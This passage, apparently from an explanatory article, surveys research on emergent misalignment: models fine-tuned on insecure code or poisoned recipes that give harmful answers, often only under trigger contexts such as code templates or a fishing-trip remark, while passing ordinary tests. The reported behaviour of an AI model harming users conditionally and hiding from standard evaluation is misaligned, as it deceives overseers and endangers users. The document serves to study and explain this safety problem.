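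The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model already learned from its pretraining text. In one version of this account, the model treats the fine-tuning examples as evidence about who would write them. Someone who competently plants security flaws without warning is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the model adopts that persona everywhere. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that different harmful fine-tunes converge on a shared internal representation, and that this general solution is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one.

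A rival explanation is that the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the weights that help with insecure code also affect unrelated behaviour. The persona paper found that dividing a fixed number of bad examples among more subjects made the misalignment broader. That fits the first account, since bad advice on many subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open, because supporters of each account have used different models, data and training methods.

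### Did the model learn an unintended rule?

Emergent misalignment has some features of systematic generalisation. The insecure-code examples fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad one about harming users. Changing only the code's apparent purpose changes the result. More varied examples favour the broader rule, as more verbs did in SCAN. Training on harmless data can also have broad effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training on outdated bird classifications unexpectedly changed the identity a model seemed to adopt.

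But a model that had fully learned to harm users would do so almost every time, and these models usually don't. Their behaviour can also depend on details of the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the original eight questions, either normally or with an instruction to put the answer in a code template. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

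| Model and share of insecure code | Ordinary prompt | Code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The helpful conversations had taught the models to answer ordinary questions well, but none showed how to answer them in a format that resembled code, and the bad behaviour persisted in that combination. It also persisted when Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples. Even GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course control gave misaligned answers when the prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

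Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. With 20% poisoned recipes in its training data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The same remark about a road trip produced none. The harmful behaviour carried over from recipes to conversation, a new combination, but only sometimes and only in the context where the model had learned to cause harm.

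Some reported effects may reflect superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. When lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

In these results, honesty seems to depend more on how closely a prompt resembles the training data than on a consistent rule, much as generalisation did in the early SCAN networks.
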